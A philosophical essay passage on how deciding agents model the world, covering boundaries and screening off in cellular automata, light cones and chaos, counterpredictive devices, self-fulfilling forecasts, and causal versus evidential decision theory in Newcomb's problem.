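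The proposal's boundary deals with this. If the subsystem is cells −99 to 110, the boundary is the contents of the two cells just outside it, −100 and 111, at each step from 0 to 99. Given the subsystem's starting contents and those 200 boundary values, nothing else in the row affects the subsystem, so screening off holds exactly. The act cannot change the boundary either, since its effects would first reach cell 111 at step 101. With a subsystem of 50 cells centred on the agent, screening off would still hold, but the act could change the boundary from step 21. The modeller would then have to work out the boundary values separately for each act.

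However, the boundary values do not exist yet when the agent chooses. It has to forecast them, and an exact forecast requires knowing the states of the distant cells. Screening off only identifies which variables would be enough if the agent knew them.

### Comparing two acts with less than a prediction

To choose between two acts, a decision-maker needs to know only how their outcomes would differ. For some rules, this difference is much easier to find than everything that would happen under either act.

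In the rule "left XOR right", a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours was 1. This is rule 90 in Stephen Wolfram's numbering of the 256 simplest rules. If two copies of a row are identical except for one flipped cell, then after one step they differ in the two cells next to it. After two steps they differ at distance two on each side, but not in the middle, because the middle cell receives a change from both neighbours and the changes cancel. After three steps they differ at distances one and three on each side, and after four steps only at distance four on each side. These differences are the same whatever the other cells contain.

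Under the rule "left AND right", a cell becomes 1 only if both neighbours were 1. After four steps, a cell contains 1 only if five cells in the starting row, spaced two apart, all contained 1. Flipping one of the five therefore changes the result only if the other four are all 1.

| Rule | Rest of the row | Cells that differ after four steps |
|---|---|---|
| XOR | anything | 2 |
| AND | all 1 | 5 |
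| AND | all 0 | 0 |
| AND | a fair coin for each cell | 5/16 on average |

Over 100 steps under XOR, a flip changes exactly eight cells, at distances of 28, 36, 92 and 100 on each side. Under AND with a random background, it changes about 8 × 10⁻²⁹ cells on average. An agent under XOR can predict which cells its flip will change without knowing anything about its surroundings, but predicting the contents of all 210 cells requires knowing all 410 starting cells.

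Bagnoli, Rechtman and Ruffo (1992), in *Damage spreading and Lyapunov exponents in cellular automata*, describe the difference with a *Boolean derivative*, which is 1 if flipping an input to the rule flips the output, and 0 if it doesn't. The derivative of XOR with respect to either neighbour is always 1. The derivative of AND with respect to the left neighbour equals the right neighbour's value, so it depends on the background. They followed flips through the 88 rules left after removing equivalent ones, then repeated the simulations while swapping a few random cells at each step. Damage died out under some rules, including AND, and kept spreading under others. Under the majority rule, where a cell takes whichever value is more common among itself and its neighbours, a single flip in a uniform row disappears in one step.

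Bounded influence combines two ideas that these results separate, that effects spread at a limited speed and that they fade with distance. The speed limit holds in every such automaton. Under AND, effects also fade, at least on a random background, but under XOR they do not. After 64 steps under XOR, a flip changes only two cells, each 64 cells away, so a model of the agent's neighbourhood would miss the flip's entire effect.

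AND can also produce a closed subsystem. Two neighbouring zeros act as a wall, because any later cell on one side that a flip on the other side would otherwise affect also depends on one of the two zeros, which is enough to fix it at 0. If the agent has such a wall on each side, nothing outside can affect the cells between the walls. *Computing functions through the orbits of dynamical systems* (2026) describes a more general case, where one end of a spreading region evolves by itself because no information enters from the other side.

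Knowing which cells will change is not enough to decide whether to flip a cell. Suppose the agent gets one unit of value for every 1 in the row after four steps under XOR. If the two cells it can change would otherwise both be 0, flipping gains 2. If both would be 1, flipping loses 2, and if they would differ, it gains nothing. Whether flipping helps therefore depends on the starting contents of the flipped cell and of the cells eight places to either side. The agent cannot affect those two distant cells within four steps, but knowing their contents would help it decide. If the starting contents are random, flipping without knowing them gains 0 on average, while an agent that knew all three cells could flip only when it helps and gain 0.5 on average.

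The background drops out completely under stronger conditions. Let the cells contain real numbers, and let each new value be the average of the two neighbours. Adding 1 to a cell adds 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16 to five cells after four steps, whatever the others contain. If the value of the row is a weighted sum of its cells, with weights w, and M is the matrix for one step, then adding δ to the starting row x changes the value by

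w·Mᵗ(x + δ) − w·Mᵗx = w·Mᵗδ

and x has disappeared. This takes two kinds of linearity, one in the dynamics and one in the value. If the agent instead cares about how many cells exceed some threshold, it has to know how close each cell already is, and the background returns. XOR fails at the same point. It is linear in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, but counting the ones in a row is not linear in that arithmetic.

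### Light, gravity and air

Physicists call the region that an event can affect its *future light cone*, and the region that can affect the event its *past light cone*. An automaton has both, and *Fermion picture for cellular automata* (2022) treats their border as defining the automaton's speed of light. In our world, light travels about 300,000 kilometres in a second, so within a second of acting, a person could affect at most a sphere of that radius, which does not reach the Moon. To predict everything in that sphere at the end of the second, we would need the starting state of a sphere with twice the radius, which does contain the Moon. In the automaton, the region we needed to know was about twice as large as the region the action could affect, but in three dimensions it has eight times the volume.

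Light cones make a very generous boundary. For the student's three-hour exam, strict prediction of the hall alone would require everything within three light-hours, which takes in the moons of Jupiter and reaches as far as Uranus. (All of this assumes that the state of a large region consists of the states of its parts, which quantum entanglement calls into question.)

The person could not collect the data anyway because, as Ismael argued, some of the data are about places from which no signal has reached her yet. *On Explaining Temporally Asymmetric Experiences* (Braddon-Mitchell and Miller 2023) illustrates this with Larry Niven's story "At the Core", in which the centre of the galaxy has exploded and a wave of radiation is heading for the earth. The sky will look normal until the wave arrives, because no light from the explosion can reach the earth before it.

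The same is true in the automaton. Our agent's most recent possible view of cell 50 is 40 steps old, and what has happened there since depends partly on cells the agent has never seen. Under XOR with a random row, even partial prediction fails. *Algebraic Theory of Patterns as Generalized Symmetries* (2022) reports that every past light cone under this rule gives the same prediction of the future cone. Each new cell is the XOR of a value the agent may have seen and one it can't have seen. The unseen value is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the new cell is too.

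Braddon-Mitchell and Miller doubt that the limit explains much about why the future seems open to us, because prediction already fails for practical reasons. Nobody could gather or process even the microscopic data within reach. This is a fair objection to using the limit to explain our experience. But better instruments and computers could reduce the practical obstacles, while the limit itself would stay the same.

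Newtonian gravity acts instantly at any distance, so moving matter anywhere has an immediate effect everywhere. In 1914 the mathematician Émile Borel calculated that moving a gram of matter near Sirius by one centimetre would change gravity on earth enough to give gas molecules here completely different paths in well under a second. According to a textbook exercise cited in Hammett's *Chaos intro billiard balls GWH*, the pull of a single electron at the edge of the universe is enough to do the same after about 60 collisions.

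Such small forces matter because collisions amplify their effects. A molecule in ordinary air travels roughly 200 times its own diameter between collisions, so a small error in where it strikes the next molecule grows by a factor of about 200 each time. After 60 collisions, which take around ten nanoseconds, the factor is about 10¹³⁸. Gravity fades with distance, as bounded influence requires, but limiting the force does not limit how much it changes where the molecules end up. If errors grow by a factor of e^λ per unit of time, leaving out an influence of size ε is safe only for a time of about ln(1/ε)/λ. Doubling that time requires squaring ε, for instance from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻²⁰.

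An automaton can show the same exponential growth even though its effects spread at a constant speed. If a difference d cells from the agent is assigned size 2⁻ᵈ, a difference that approaches by one cell per step doubles in size at every step. *Predictability* uses a measure of this kind to connect the steady spread of flips with the exponential growth of errors in chaotic systems.

Relativity restores a limit, because any effect of the gram near Sirius takes more than eight years to reach Earth. Effects within the air travel more slowly. *Generalized quantum measurement* notes that, leaving radiation aside, the speed of sound determines how many molecules a displaced molecule can affect, and that this number eventually grows as the cube of the time. After one second, the molecules it can affect lie within a sphere with a radius of about 340 metres.

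But chaos need not make choice impossible. Hammett adds that butterflies flapping their wings can't make it snow in New York in July. The flapping might change the number of rainy days from seven to six, or move the rain from 30 July to 28 July. The student's decision to study probably changes which days it rains next month, but he has no reason to expect better weather from one choice than from the other. If both acts give each kind of weather the same probability, the weather cancels from the difference in expected value, although it won't cancel from the difference between the actual outcomes. A farmer deciding whether to seed clouds can't ignore the weather in this way, because seeding could change the probability of rain.

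### What a model may leave out, and at what cost

Exact boundaries are so large that useful models have to be approximate. These models leave things out for different reasons, and how their errors behave depends on the reason.

Screening off is the strictest. In a diagram where arrows run from causes to effects, the *Markov blanket* of a variable consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Given the blanket, the variable is independent of everything else in the diagram. Under the XOR rule, the blanket of a cell contains six cells: the two that produced it, the two that it helps to produce at the next step, and the two cells at distance two that help to produce them. The last pair belongs in the blanket because learning a cell's value makes the two cells that produced it evidence about each other. If the cell became 1, for example, those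 two had different values. A chooser can't use the two cells at the next step, because they are still in her future.

A blanket can also be larger than necessary if much of it makes no difference to what follows. *Spacetime Symmetries, Invariant Sets, and Additive Subdynamics of Cellular Automata* (2018) groups past light cones together if they give the same probabilities for the future cone. The group is then the smallest summary that predicts the future cone as well as the whole past cone does. *Quantifying Self-Organization in Cyclic Cellular Automata* measures how much information a summary carries about the future cone, so we can state in bits how much a cruder summary loses.

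Measuring the loss in probability is more useful for a decision. Suppose including the rest of the world would change the probability of any event in the subsystem by at most δ, and the best and worst values there differ by R. The expected value of each act is then wrong by at most δR. By the rule given earlier, the ranking of two acts is secure if their calculated expected values differ by more than 2δR. In the causal version of the exam, the two choices differed by 1 and passing was worth 10. A modeller who left out the temperature of the hall would still rank the choices correctly if temperature changed the probability of passing by less than 0.05.

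In 1961 the economists Herbert Simon and Albert Ando analyzed *nearly decomposable* systems, in which interactions are strong within each part and weak between parts. They showed that in the short run each part behaves almost as if it were alone, while in the long run the parts affect one another mainly through their averages. Simon later gave the example of a building in which heat moves quickly between the cubicles of a room and slowly between rooms. Each room soon reaches a single temperature, but the whole building does so only much later.

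Suppose one room starts at 20 degrees and the room next door at 10, and each hour each room's temperature moves towards the other's by about 1% of the difference. A model of the warm room alone predicts that it will stay at 20 degrees, and that if a heater warms it by one degree, the extra degree will stay too.

| Hours | Error in the predicted temperature | Error in the effect of one extra degree |
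|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 4.3 | 0.43 |

Both errors grow with time, so the model is good only over a period long enough for the cubicles to even out, if one temperature is to describe the room, and short enough for the neighbours not to matter. The second error is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to use the heater. It is the same however cold the room next door is, because this kind of heat flow is linear, so she needs to know how leaky the wall is but not what is on the other side. But if she cares only about keeping the pipes from freezing, she has to know how close the room is to zero.

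Near-decomposability requires weak interactions, whereas *abstraction* can deal with strong ones by discarding detail. In *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, John Wentworth describes abstraction as throwing away information while still being able to answer some questions reliably. A street map omits potholes but still gives the distance between two museums. The number of particles in a gas and their average energy are enough to predict its pressure, though not the path of any molecule. Wentworth adds that a model used for decisions must be causal and must represent at least the parts of the world that the agent's computations or actions will change.

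In later posts, Wentworth connected abstraction with distance. Noise between two far-apart places wipes out most of what one could reveal about the other, and a good summary keeps only what survives. Gravity gives a similar result without any noise. Take two equal stars a distance ℓ apart, and look at them along the line that joins them from a distance R. Treating them as one star with their combined mass, halfway between them, gives a pull that is too small by a fraction of about

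¾ · (ℓ/R)²

At a distance of ten times their separation, the error in their pull is about 0.75%, and at a hundred times it is 0.0075%. The model includes the distant stars only as a mass and a position. That is enough to estimate their pull, but as Borel's gram shows, it can't reliably predict the later paths of individual molecules. An abstraction is accurate only for particular questions, so a chooser who starts to care about something new may need a new one.

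Whatever remains can be modeled as noise. Milburn, Shrapnel and Evans (2023), in *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism*, define an open system as one whose internal interactions are much stronger than its interactions with anything outside. They accept that this depends on the time scale, because "in the long run, even small interactions will matter". Their laws for open systems are therefore random, even if the laws for the whole closed system are not.

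They build a simple physical agent on this basis. It has an actuator that acts on the world, a sensor that the world acts on, and a learning machine between them. The agent fires particles at a small hill. Slow particles roll back and the sensor registers them, while fast ones get over the top and never return. By comparing its predictions with what the sensor registers, the learning machine learns that slow particles return and fast ones don't. The agent's model of the world is just this function from acts to sensations. It leaves out the many small background particles that keep hitting the machinery. These sometimes trip the actuator or the sensor by accident, so they appear only as an error rate.

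That rate can be small but never zero. *Causal asymmetry from the perspective of a causal agent* (Evans, Milburn and Shrapnel, 2021) explains why with the fluctuation-dissipation theorem, a result from statistical physics. When a large molecule moves through a fluid, the collisions that slow it also jolt it at random, so it can't have friction without noise. Sensors, actuators and learning machines all lose energy to their surroundings, so they all pick up noise from those surroundings too. Cooling would reduce the noise, but in classical physics it would also slow the learning. The paper also argues that the agent's equipment limits where it can draw the line between system and environment. An agent with only a lamp and a light detector will model light, and everything else can affect its model only as error.

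Errors of this kind do surprisingly little harm to a comparison. Suppose that an agent who tries to do the first of two acts does the second by accident with probability p₁, that the reverse happens with probability p₂, and that the acts are worth u₁ and u₂ when they succeed. The difference in expected value between the two attempts is

(1 − p₁ − p₂)(u₁ − u₂)

With error rates of 5% each, the gap shrinks by a tenth and the better act stays better. The ranking reverses only if p₁ + p₂ exceeds 1. The calculation assumes that the errors are otherwise unrelated to the outcome. If the same outside influence both jolts the actuator and changes the acts' values, or if the choice and the surroundings share a past cause, a single error rate is no longer enough to describe what the model leaves out.

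## A device that does the opposite of what is predicted

In the cellular automaton, predictions failed because of cells the agent had not seen. A prediction can also fail when the predictor has seen everything. For example, a box with a keyboard, a green light and a red light might flash red when someone types the prediction "green", and green when someone types "red". Ismael calls such a machine a *counterpredictive device* and points out that it is easy to build from deterministic parts.

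Suppose an engineer has to type in her prediction of what the box will do. If P is the colour she types and A is the colour that flashes, her prediction is right when P = A. But the wiring makes A = not-P, and no colour satisfies both equations, however much she knows about the circuits. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, add a rule for what the predictor does when there is no solution, such as typing "green". The engineer can then work out that the box will flash red. She can write "red" on a slip of paper, keep it in her pocket and be right, but if she typed "red", the box would flash green.

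### From Scriven to Ismael

Karl Popper argued in 1950 that prediction has limits even in classical physics. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, added the case of a person who cares more about surprising a predictor than about which option he ends up with. He has the same information as the predictor and enough computing power to work out the prediction without being told it. If the information implied that he would choose a particular option, he would discover this and choose another. Scriven concluded that the information must either contain a falsehood or imply no prediction.

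He compared this to Kurt Gödel's proof that a consistent system of arithmetic leaves some statement unprovable, however much we strengthen it. New information makes new predictions possible, but others always remain impossible. But a chooser with n options can falsify at most n − 1 different predictions at once, so if two people type different colours into two keyboards on the same box, one of them will be right.

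Critics replied to Scriven's chapter before it was in print. *On an Example of Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1964) consists of comments from a meeting in May 1963. Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found that Scriven had tacitly assumed that the predictor and the chooser can both finish their calculations. The more either one calculates, the more the other has to calculate to keep up. Suppose that, to finish, each needs at least one step more than the other has. Then a predictor with 1,000 steps correctly predicts a chooser with 900, a chooser with 1,000 escapes a predictor with 900, and if both have 1,000, neither finishes. For every predictor there is a chooser who can escape it, but it does not follow that any single chooser can escape every predictor.

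This objection does not affect the box with the keyboard, because the box only reads what the engineer types and calculates almost nothing. Rummens and Cuypers also fix the time of the prediction some way ahead of the act, so that the predictor cannot succeed by waiting until the box has no time to react.

They find a different mistake in Scriven's proof. He treats "the information implies A" as if it meant "someone in the situation can derive A and stay right". Let x be the complete state of the world at noon, and let g and h be the rules by which the laws derive P and A from it:

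P = g(x)
A = h(x)

An observer outside the world predicts correctly if their prediction P* equals A. Such a P* always exists, because nothing else constrains it. The laws have already fixed the engineer's prediction P, so P = A is an extra condition that may or may not hold, and with the box it never holds. The box cannot make the observer's correct prediction wrong, because that would require A = not-A.

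Ismael uses the puzzle to test whether determinism implies that some system inside the world could learn enough about the past to calculate the whole future. Suppose it did, and we connected that system to the box. The past would guarantee one colour, but the same information about the past would travel through the keyboard and cause the other. She compares this to a time-travel story in which a rocket sends a probe into the past unless a sensor has already detected the probe's arrival, so the rocket fires if and only if it doesn't. Such stories stay consistent only if something always goes wrong, such as a gun jamming or someone slipping on a banana peel, and the world's starting conditions would have to ensure this. Ordinary deterministic laws don't restrict starting conditions in this way, so Ismael concludes that we were wrong to assume a perfect predictor inside the world.

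Her reason, given at the start, is that nothing inside the world can have the complete information that fixes a future event. If the box needs a tenth of a second between reading the prediction and flashing, influences from a shell of space 30,000 kilometres thick can still reach it after the engineer types. The box can't use all the facts that fix the flash, because they are not all in its past until the flash happens.

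The missing shell of data hardly matters for a box on a workbench. The engineer can predict the box's behavior almost perfectly if she doesn't tell it her prediction. If she types her prediction in, she will fail even with the missing data. Ismael accepts that these are separate points. The missing information explains why determinism doesn't guarantee a perfect predictor, and the prediction's effect on the box explains why a prediction announced to it will fail.

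Philosophers disagree about whether the paradox matters for free will. Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, uses it to try to refute a form of determinism that would rule out free will. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) denies that it has any implications for determinism or for the predictability of deterministic systems. The slip of paper in the engineer's pocket supports the second view, at least about the box. Rummens and Cuypers add that unpredictability is neither sufficient nor necessary for freedom. The box is not free, while someone who helps a neighbour mend a shed may be free even if everyone expected it.

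### Why a smaller model does not help

If the world contains only the predictor and the box, each with a single bit of memory, the model leaves nothing out, so screening off cannot fail and no distant influence can interfere. The equation P = not-P still has no solution. The same is true for a student who reacts against forecasts and models only himself, his room and his own forecast of whether he will study. A subsystem that contains both the chooser and the prediction of his choice has the global-predictions problem on a smaller scale.

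The engineer can avoid this problem by asking what the box will do if she types each color. If she types "green", it flashes red, and if she types "red", it flashes green. These two conditionals describe the box completely, so she can control it perfectly through the same keyboard that she can't use to predict it. If she wants a red light, she types "green". The act-as-input assumption is that she treats what she types as an input and doesn't try to derive it. This doesn't require her typing to be undetermined.

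In many cases a predictor can safely ignore her own effect on what she predicts. Rummens and Cuypers give the example of calculating where Jupiter will be on a certain date. The calculation is a physical process that exerts a gravitational pull on Jupiter, but the pull is far too weak to matter. They add that the separation is never complete, because the predictor would need a perfect one-way membrane that let information in and no influence out. Bounded influence helps here by keeping the prediction from affecting its target, but it can't help when the target receives the prediction and responds to it.

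### Predictions that come true because someone announces them

The box reacts as strongly as possible, whereas voters may react by degrees. Suppose that when a pollster announces that a share p of voters will support a candidate, some of her supporters stay at home because she looks safe, and her actual share is

f(p) = 0.8 − 0.5p

If the pollster announces 80%, she gets 40%, and if he announces 40%, she gets 60%. But if he announces 53.3%, she gets 53.3%, because p = 0.8 − 0.5p has the solution p = 0.8/1.5. A value that a function leaves unchanged is a *fixed point*. If the pollster did not know the formula but could keep correcting his announcement to match the latest result, he would go from 60% to 50%, then 55%, then 52.5%, halving his error each time.

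Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon, in the same year, used fixed points to answer the claim that nobody can make a correct public prediction about people who react to it. Suppose f(p), the share that results when p is announced, is continuous and always between 0 and 1. Then f(p) − p can't be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1. Because it is continuous, it must equal zero at some p from 0 to 1, and announcing that p gives a correct prediction. For several shares predicted at once, the same result follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

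If f jumps, it may have no fixed point. Suppose the candidate gets 55% whenever the pollster announces 50% or less, and 45% whenever he announces more. Then every announcement is wrong. Scriven thought such a jump was realistic, because 50% is where the forecast switches from one winner to the other.

Critics have also objected to treating votes as continuous, since voters come in whole numbers. With ten voters and the formula above, rounding halves up, announcing five votes produces six and announcing six produces five, and no announcement is exactly right. But the pollster can come within one vote, and could do the same with a thousand voters, so whole-number votes are a much smaller problem than a large jump.

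Scriven claimed that a chooser can falsify statistical predictions as easily as definite ones, for instance by choosing an option (100 − r)% of the time when the prediction is r%. But this rule makes a prediction of 50% true. To falsify every probability announced to it, the box needs a rule that makes its chance of flashing green jump at some announced probability. For example, it could always flash red if the announced probability of green is at least 50%, and always flash green if it is lower.

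A forecaster could still do well on average against that box. If she announces 49% and 51% on alternate days, her average forecast is 50%, and green flashes on half the days. But green flashes on every day she announces 49%. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions affect them. Its methods include *outcome indistinguishability*, which requires only that a chosen set of statistical tests cannot distinguish the predicted outcomes from the real ones. This is a weaker requirement than getting each case right, so the result is compatible with the box existing.

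Correct public predictions are harder to make for an economy than for the two-candidate election. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data. Even when a fixed point exists, the predictor must be able to find it. Scriven observed that Simon's pollster knows how the voters would have voted without the announcement and how they react to it, while the voters know neither. A rich voter who paid for the same research could spoil the prediction.

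There can also be too many fixed points. If depositors hear that nobody will withdraw money from a bank, nobody does, and if they hear that everyone will, everyone does. A forecaster who cares only about being right has no reason to prefer either announcement, although the depositors do. Ismael describes the purest case, a computer that has to answer the question "What word is about to appear on your screen?" Every answer is correct, so its designers can let it choose the answer whose effects they like best, and Ismael thinks of decisions in the same way.

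### Is the act open, or only unknown?

There are several arguments for treating the act as an input, and they support different conclusions. An act is *open* relative to some facts if those facts and the laws together allow more than one act. An act is *unknown* if the chooser can't work out which act it will be. In a deterministic world, no act is open relative to the complete state, although many are unknown.

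Wolfgang Spohn proposed in 1977 that a decision model should contain no probabilities for the options it compares, and Levi's thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction leads to the same rule. One argument for the rule uses bets. Normally, someone who would pay up to 0.7 for a ticket worth 1 if it rains gives rain a probability of 70%. But suppose the student from the causal version of the exam, where studying was worth 4.5 and not studying 5.5, is offered a ticket that pays out if he studies. If the ticket pays 2, it is worth buying for anything less than 1, because he can buy it and then study. If it pays 10, it is worth buying for anything less than 9. Read as probabilities of studying, these prices would be 50% and 90%, but each is just the payout minus the 1 he loses by studying, so neither measures what he believes.

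Levi also argued that a chooser who is certain that she will choose rationally, and who knows which option is best, has to give the others a probability of zero. She then no longer regards them as possible, so they aren't options.

Joyce replied in 2002 that Levi relied on a flawed account of how to measure belief. On Joyce's view, the ticket changes the student's situation, so it is a poor way to find out what he believed beforehand, but he may still have believed something. Joyce also argued that people need beliefs about their own decisions to act deliberately, and that such beliefs are self-fulfilling.

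I find Joyce more convincing about belief, but Spohn's rule could be a good rule for models. It avoids dividing by zero, because an act with no probability doesn't have a probability of zero, but P(S | A) then has to be a basic quantity rather than a ratio. The rule doesn't show that the act is open or even unknown, since the student's act may be fixed and his flatmate may know what it is. It also doesn't specify what the student should do if he finds a trustworthy forecast of his own choice.

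Another approach starts with an agent who can observe and act, and defines physical laws by what such an agent could test. For example, someone able to strike a match could find the law "struck matches light" to be false. The act is therefore an input from the start. This becomes difficult when the agent suspects that it is running on some computer C. If it could calculate C's next output before acting, it could do something else and refute that suspicion. But simulating C up to step t takes the agent at least t steps, and by then it has already acted.

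A much faster computer could run a copy of C and show the agent the result early. The message would then be part of what the agent observes, so the computer would have to find a message that the agent makes true after reading it. This is the pollster's problem again. If the agent, like the box, does the opposite of what is predicted, no such message exists.

The argument from simulation is weaker than it looks, because a program can sometimes be predicted without simulating it. Suppose a program counts to a million and then prints "left". Anyone who reads its last line can predict the output immediately, and so could the program if it could inspect its own code. The physicist Seth Lloyd made a more general argument from Alan Turing's proof that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. He argues that an agent therefore has no general method for telling whether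 it will reach a decision, and that finding out what the decision will be takes at least as much work as deciding. Ismael replies that an easier method of prediction would change nothing, because the agent could still use the result to do the opposite.

Both computational arguments show at most that the act is unknown, since C's output at step t is fixed whether or not anyone can calculate it early. That may be enough for a real choice. Gary Drescher argued in *Good and Real* that a machine can make real choices even if its every act was fixed from the start, as long as it makes sense to ask whether a different act would have served its goals better.

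Rovelli (2020), in *Agency in Physics*, looks for agents in what a physical description leaves out. Compressing a gas heats it, whether a person pushes a piston or the wind drives air down a mountainside. Someone studying the gas can call either the person or the wind an agent, because she isn't interested in what caused them to act. An *independent* agent, such as a man deciding whether to open a door, has internal workings too complex for us to reconstruct, so the large-scale facts about him and his surroundings allow several outcomes, even if the microscopic facts allow only one.

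In Rovelli's simple model of such a choice, a hot body occasionally touches one of N cooler ones and warms it. Which one it warms depends on microscopic details, so the large-scale past is compatible with N different futures. Picking one of eight produces three bits of information, which the heat flow offsets by increasing entropy, a measure of disorder. If everything were at the same temperature, nothing could choose in this sense.

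The large-scale facts therefore leave the act open, while the complete facts settle it, even if no one knows what it will be. Rovelli says as much when he describes agency as ignoring some physical links. His account explains why a model can leave out the causes of an act better than it explains why a chooser should leave them out. We can derive a simple chess program's moves from its rules, so it isn't an independent agent, but it still has to compare possible moves before it makes one.

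In *The Open Universe*, Ismael argues that the openness of the future is more than ignorance. A parent who turns on the light to see whether the children are asleep may wake them, but there was already a fact about whether they were asleep, and the light only spoiled the attempt to find out. Ismael thinks predicting one's own decision is more like reaching for a floating object that the movement of one's arm pushes away. Someone may spend all night settling on the cautious option, hear her partner say that he knew she would, and angrily do the opposite. More information wouldn't have given her a stable prediction, because she could have reacted to that information too. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller understand Ismael as trying to explain such experiences without supposing that the present really moves through time.

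On Ismael's account, the chooser sets her decision freely, but the act that follows may also depend on other things, such as mood, hunger or strength of will. If someone who decides to get up at six actually gets up then only 60% of the time, her model should take the decision as its input and assign a probability of 0.6 to getting up.

Hearing a prediction about her choice may lead a person to act differently and so make the prediction false. This doesn't show that the complete state of the world allows two different acts. Whether the prediction fails depends on how she is disposed to react, and a person who always did what she heard she would do could be given correct predictions every time.

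Ismael also argues that the future is open in a stronger sense, because the chooser's past light cone leaves several futures possible. This is correct, but a falling stone's past light cone also leaves open where the stone will be in a second, and nobody concludes that the stone has a choice. Unlike the student's behavior, the stone's fall doesn't depend on whether anyone announces a prediction of it.

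## Newcomb's problem and the twin: an outside correlated with the choice

The engineer could predict the contrary box's colour as long as she kept her prediction secret. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor also keeps his prediction secret, but he has already acted on it. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced it to philosophers.

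In Newcomb's problem, a chooser faces two boxes. The transparent one contains 1,000 dollars, and the opaque one contains either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. She can take the opaque box alone or take both. Yesterday a predictor put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. She knows all of this. In the version used in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023), the predictor has been right in 99% of earlier cases.

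EDT uses the probability of the million given each act:

One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000
Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000

CDT uses a single probability q that the million is there, because nothing the chooser does now can put it in or take it out:

One box: 1,000,000q
Both boxes: 1,000,000q + 1,000

So EDT recommends taking one box, and CDT recommends taking both, because taking both is worth 1,000 more whatever q is. The theories disagree even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. If his accuracy is p for both choices, EDT favours one box when 1,000,000p > 1,000,000(1 − p) + 1,000, that is, when p is above 0.5005. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, point out that employers predict whether staff will be trustworthy and parents predict what their children intend, usually with accuracy above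 that threshold.

According to the *Preface to this edition* (2016) of Eells's book on the subject, Nozick presented the problem as a conflict between Jeffrey's expected utility and the principle of dominance. He also noticed that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but people divide almost evenly over what it is. Philosophers are still divided. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* cites a 2020 survey in which 39.0% of professional philosophers favoured taking both boxes and 31.2% favoured taking one.

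### A twin in place of the predictor

In a prisoner's dilemma, two people each do better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both do worse if both are selfish than if neither is. The philosopher David Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, gave the dilemma payoffs that match those in Newcomb's boxes. Two separated prisoners are each offered 1,000 dollars, and each receives a million dollars if the other refuses the offer. The table shows what the first prisoner gets.

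| First prisoner | Second takes the thousand | Second refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the thousand | 1,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Refuses it | 0 | 1,000,000 |

Lewis argued that this is two Newcomb problems, one for each prisoner. He removed details of the original story that make no difference to the choice. The prediction needn't come before the act, as long as the act doesn't affect it. Nobody has to make a prediction at all, if the million depends on some process that could be used to make one. The best such process is a simulation, in which a replica of the chooser faces a replica of her problem. The replica could be an atom-for-atom copy, a pattern of beads on an abacus, or another person in the same situation, such as the second prisoner.

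The second prisoner is probably a poor replica of the first, but EDT can still recommend that she refuse the thousand. Lewis averaged the probability that the prisoners match if she takes it and the probability that they match if she refuses. EDT recommends refusing when this average is above 0.5005. Suppose she thinks the second prisoner would match her with probability 0.7 if she takes the thousand and 0.4 if she refuses. The average is 0.55, and her expected payoff is 400,000 for refusing and 301,000 for taking it.

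Nozick had already described the extreme case, in which the prisoners are twins who are certain to choose alike. Either both refuse and get 1,000,000 each, or both take and get 1,000 each, so EDT recommends refusing. CDT still recommends taking, since each prisoner gets 1,000 more that way whatever the other does. Lewis agreed with CDT, however alike the prisoners might be.

Critics have objected that choosers in Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma may not know the same things. One critic accepted that many particular cases are both, but doubted that every prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem. The twin case avoids this objection because each prisoner knows how similar the other is. Lewis also used the comparison to answer people who dismiss Newcomb's problem as too fanciful to teach us anything, since prisoner's dilemmas are, he wrote, "deplorably common in real life".

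### Two models of the same choice

Modeling only a subsystem gives a very small model of the boxes. The act is a, the boundary b is the amount in the opaque box, and the rule f adds 1,000 to that amount if the chooser takes both boxes. The predictor belongs to the remainder. Screening off holds exactly because, given the amount in the opaque box, nothing else about the predictor affects the chooser's payoff. If the million has the same probability q whichever act the chooser takes, the model gives CDT's answer, which is to take both boxes.

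A larger model adds c, the chooser's state yesterday, which inclined her towards taking either one box or both. The predictor examined c and read it correctly with probability 0.99. Her act today also follows from c, with exceptions rare enough to leave out of the arithmetic. Suppose each inclination has a probability of one half before she thinks about her choice. The results depend on how she uses the model.

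| Calculation in the larger model | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Set the act, c unknown | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| Condition on the act, c unknown | 990,000 | 11,000 |
| Set c | 990,000 | 11,000 |
| Set or condition on the act, c known to favour one box | 990,000 | 991,000 |
| Set or condition on the act, c known to favour both | 10,000 | 11,000 |

Setting the act removes its dependence on c, so the probability of the million stays at one half. Setting c changes both the act and the prediction. The last two rows repeat Eells's defence of EDT, in which the chooser's knowledge of her own inclination screens off her act from the prediction, so EDT also recommends both boxes.

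Enlarging the model therefore doesn't settle the question. A chooser who sets the act ranks the options the same way in the large model as in the small one. An evidential theorist can also get her answer from the small model, by giving the million a probability of 0.99 if she takes one box and 0.01 if she takes both. She doesn't have to represent the predictor, but she needs to know his record to assign these probabilities, and she can only learn it from outside the model.

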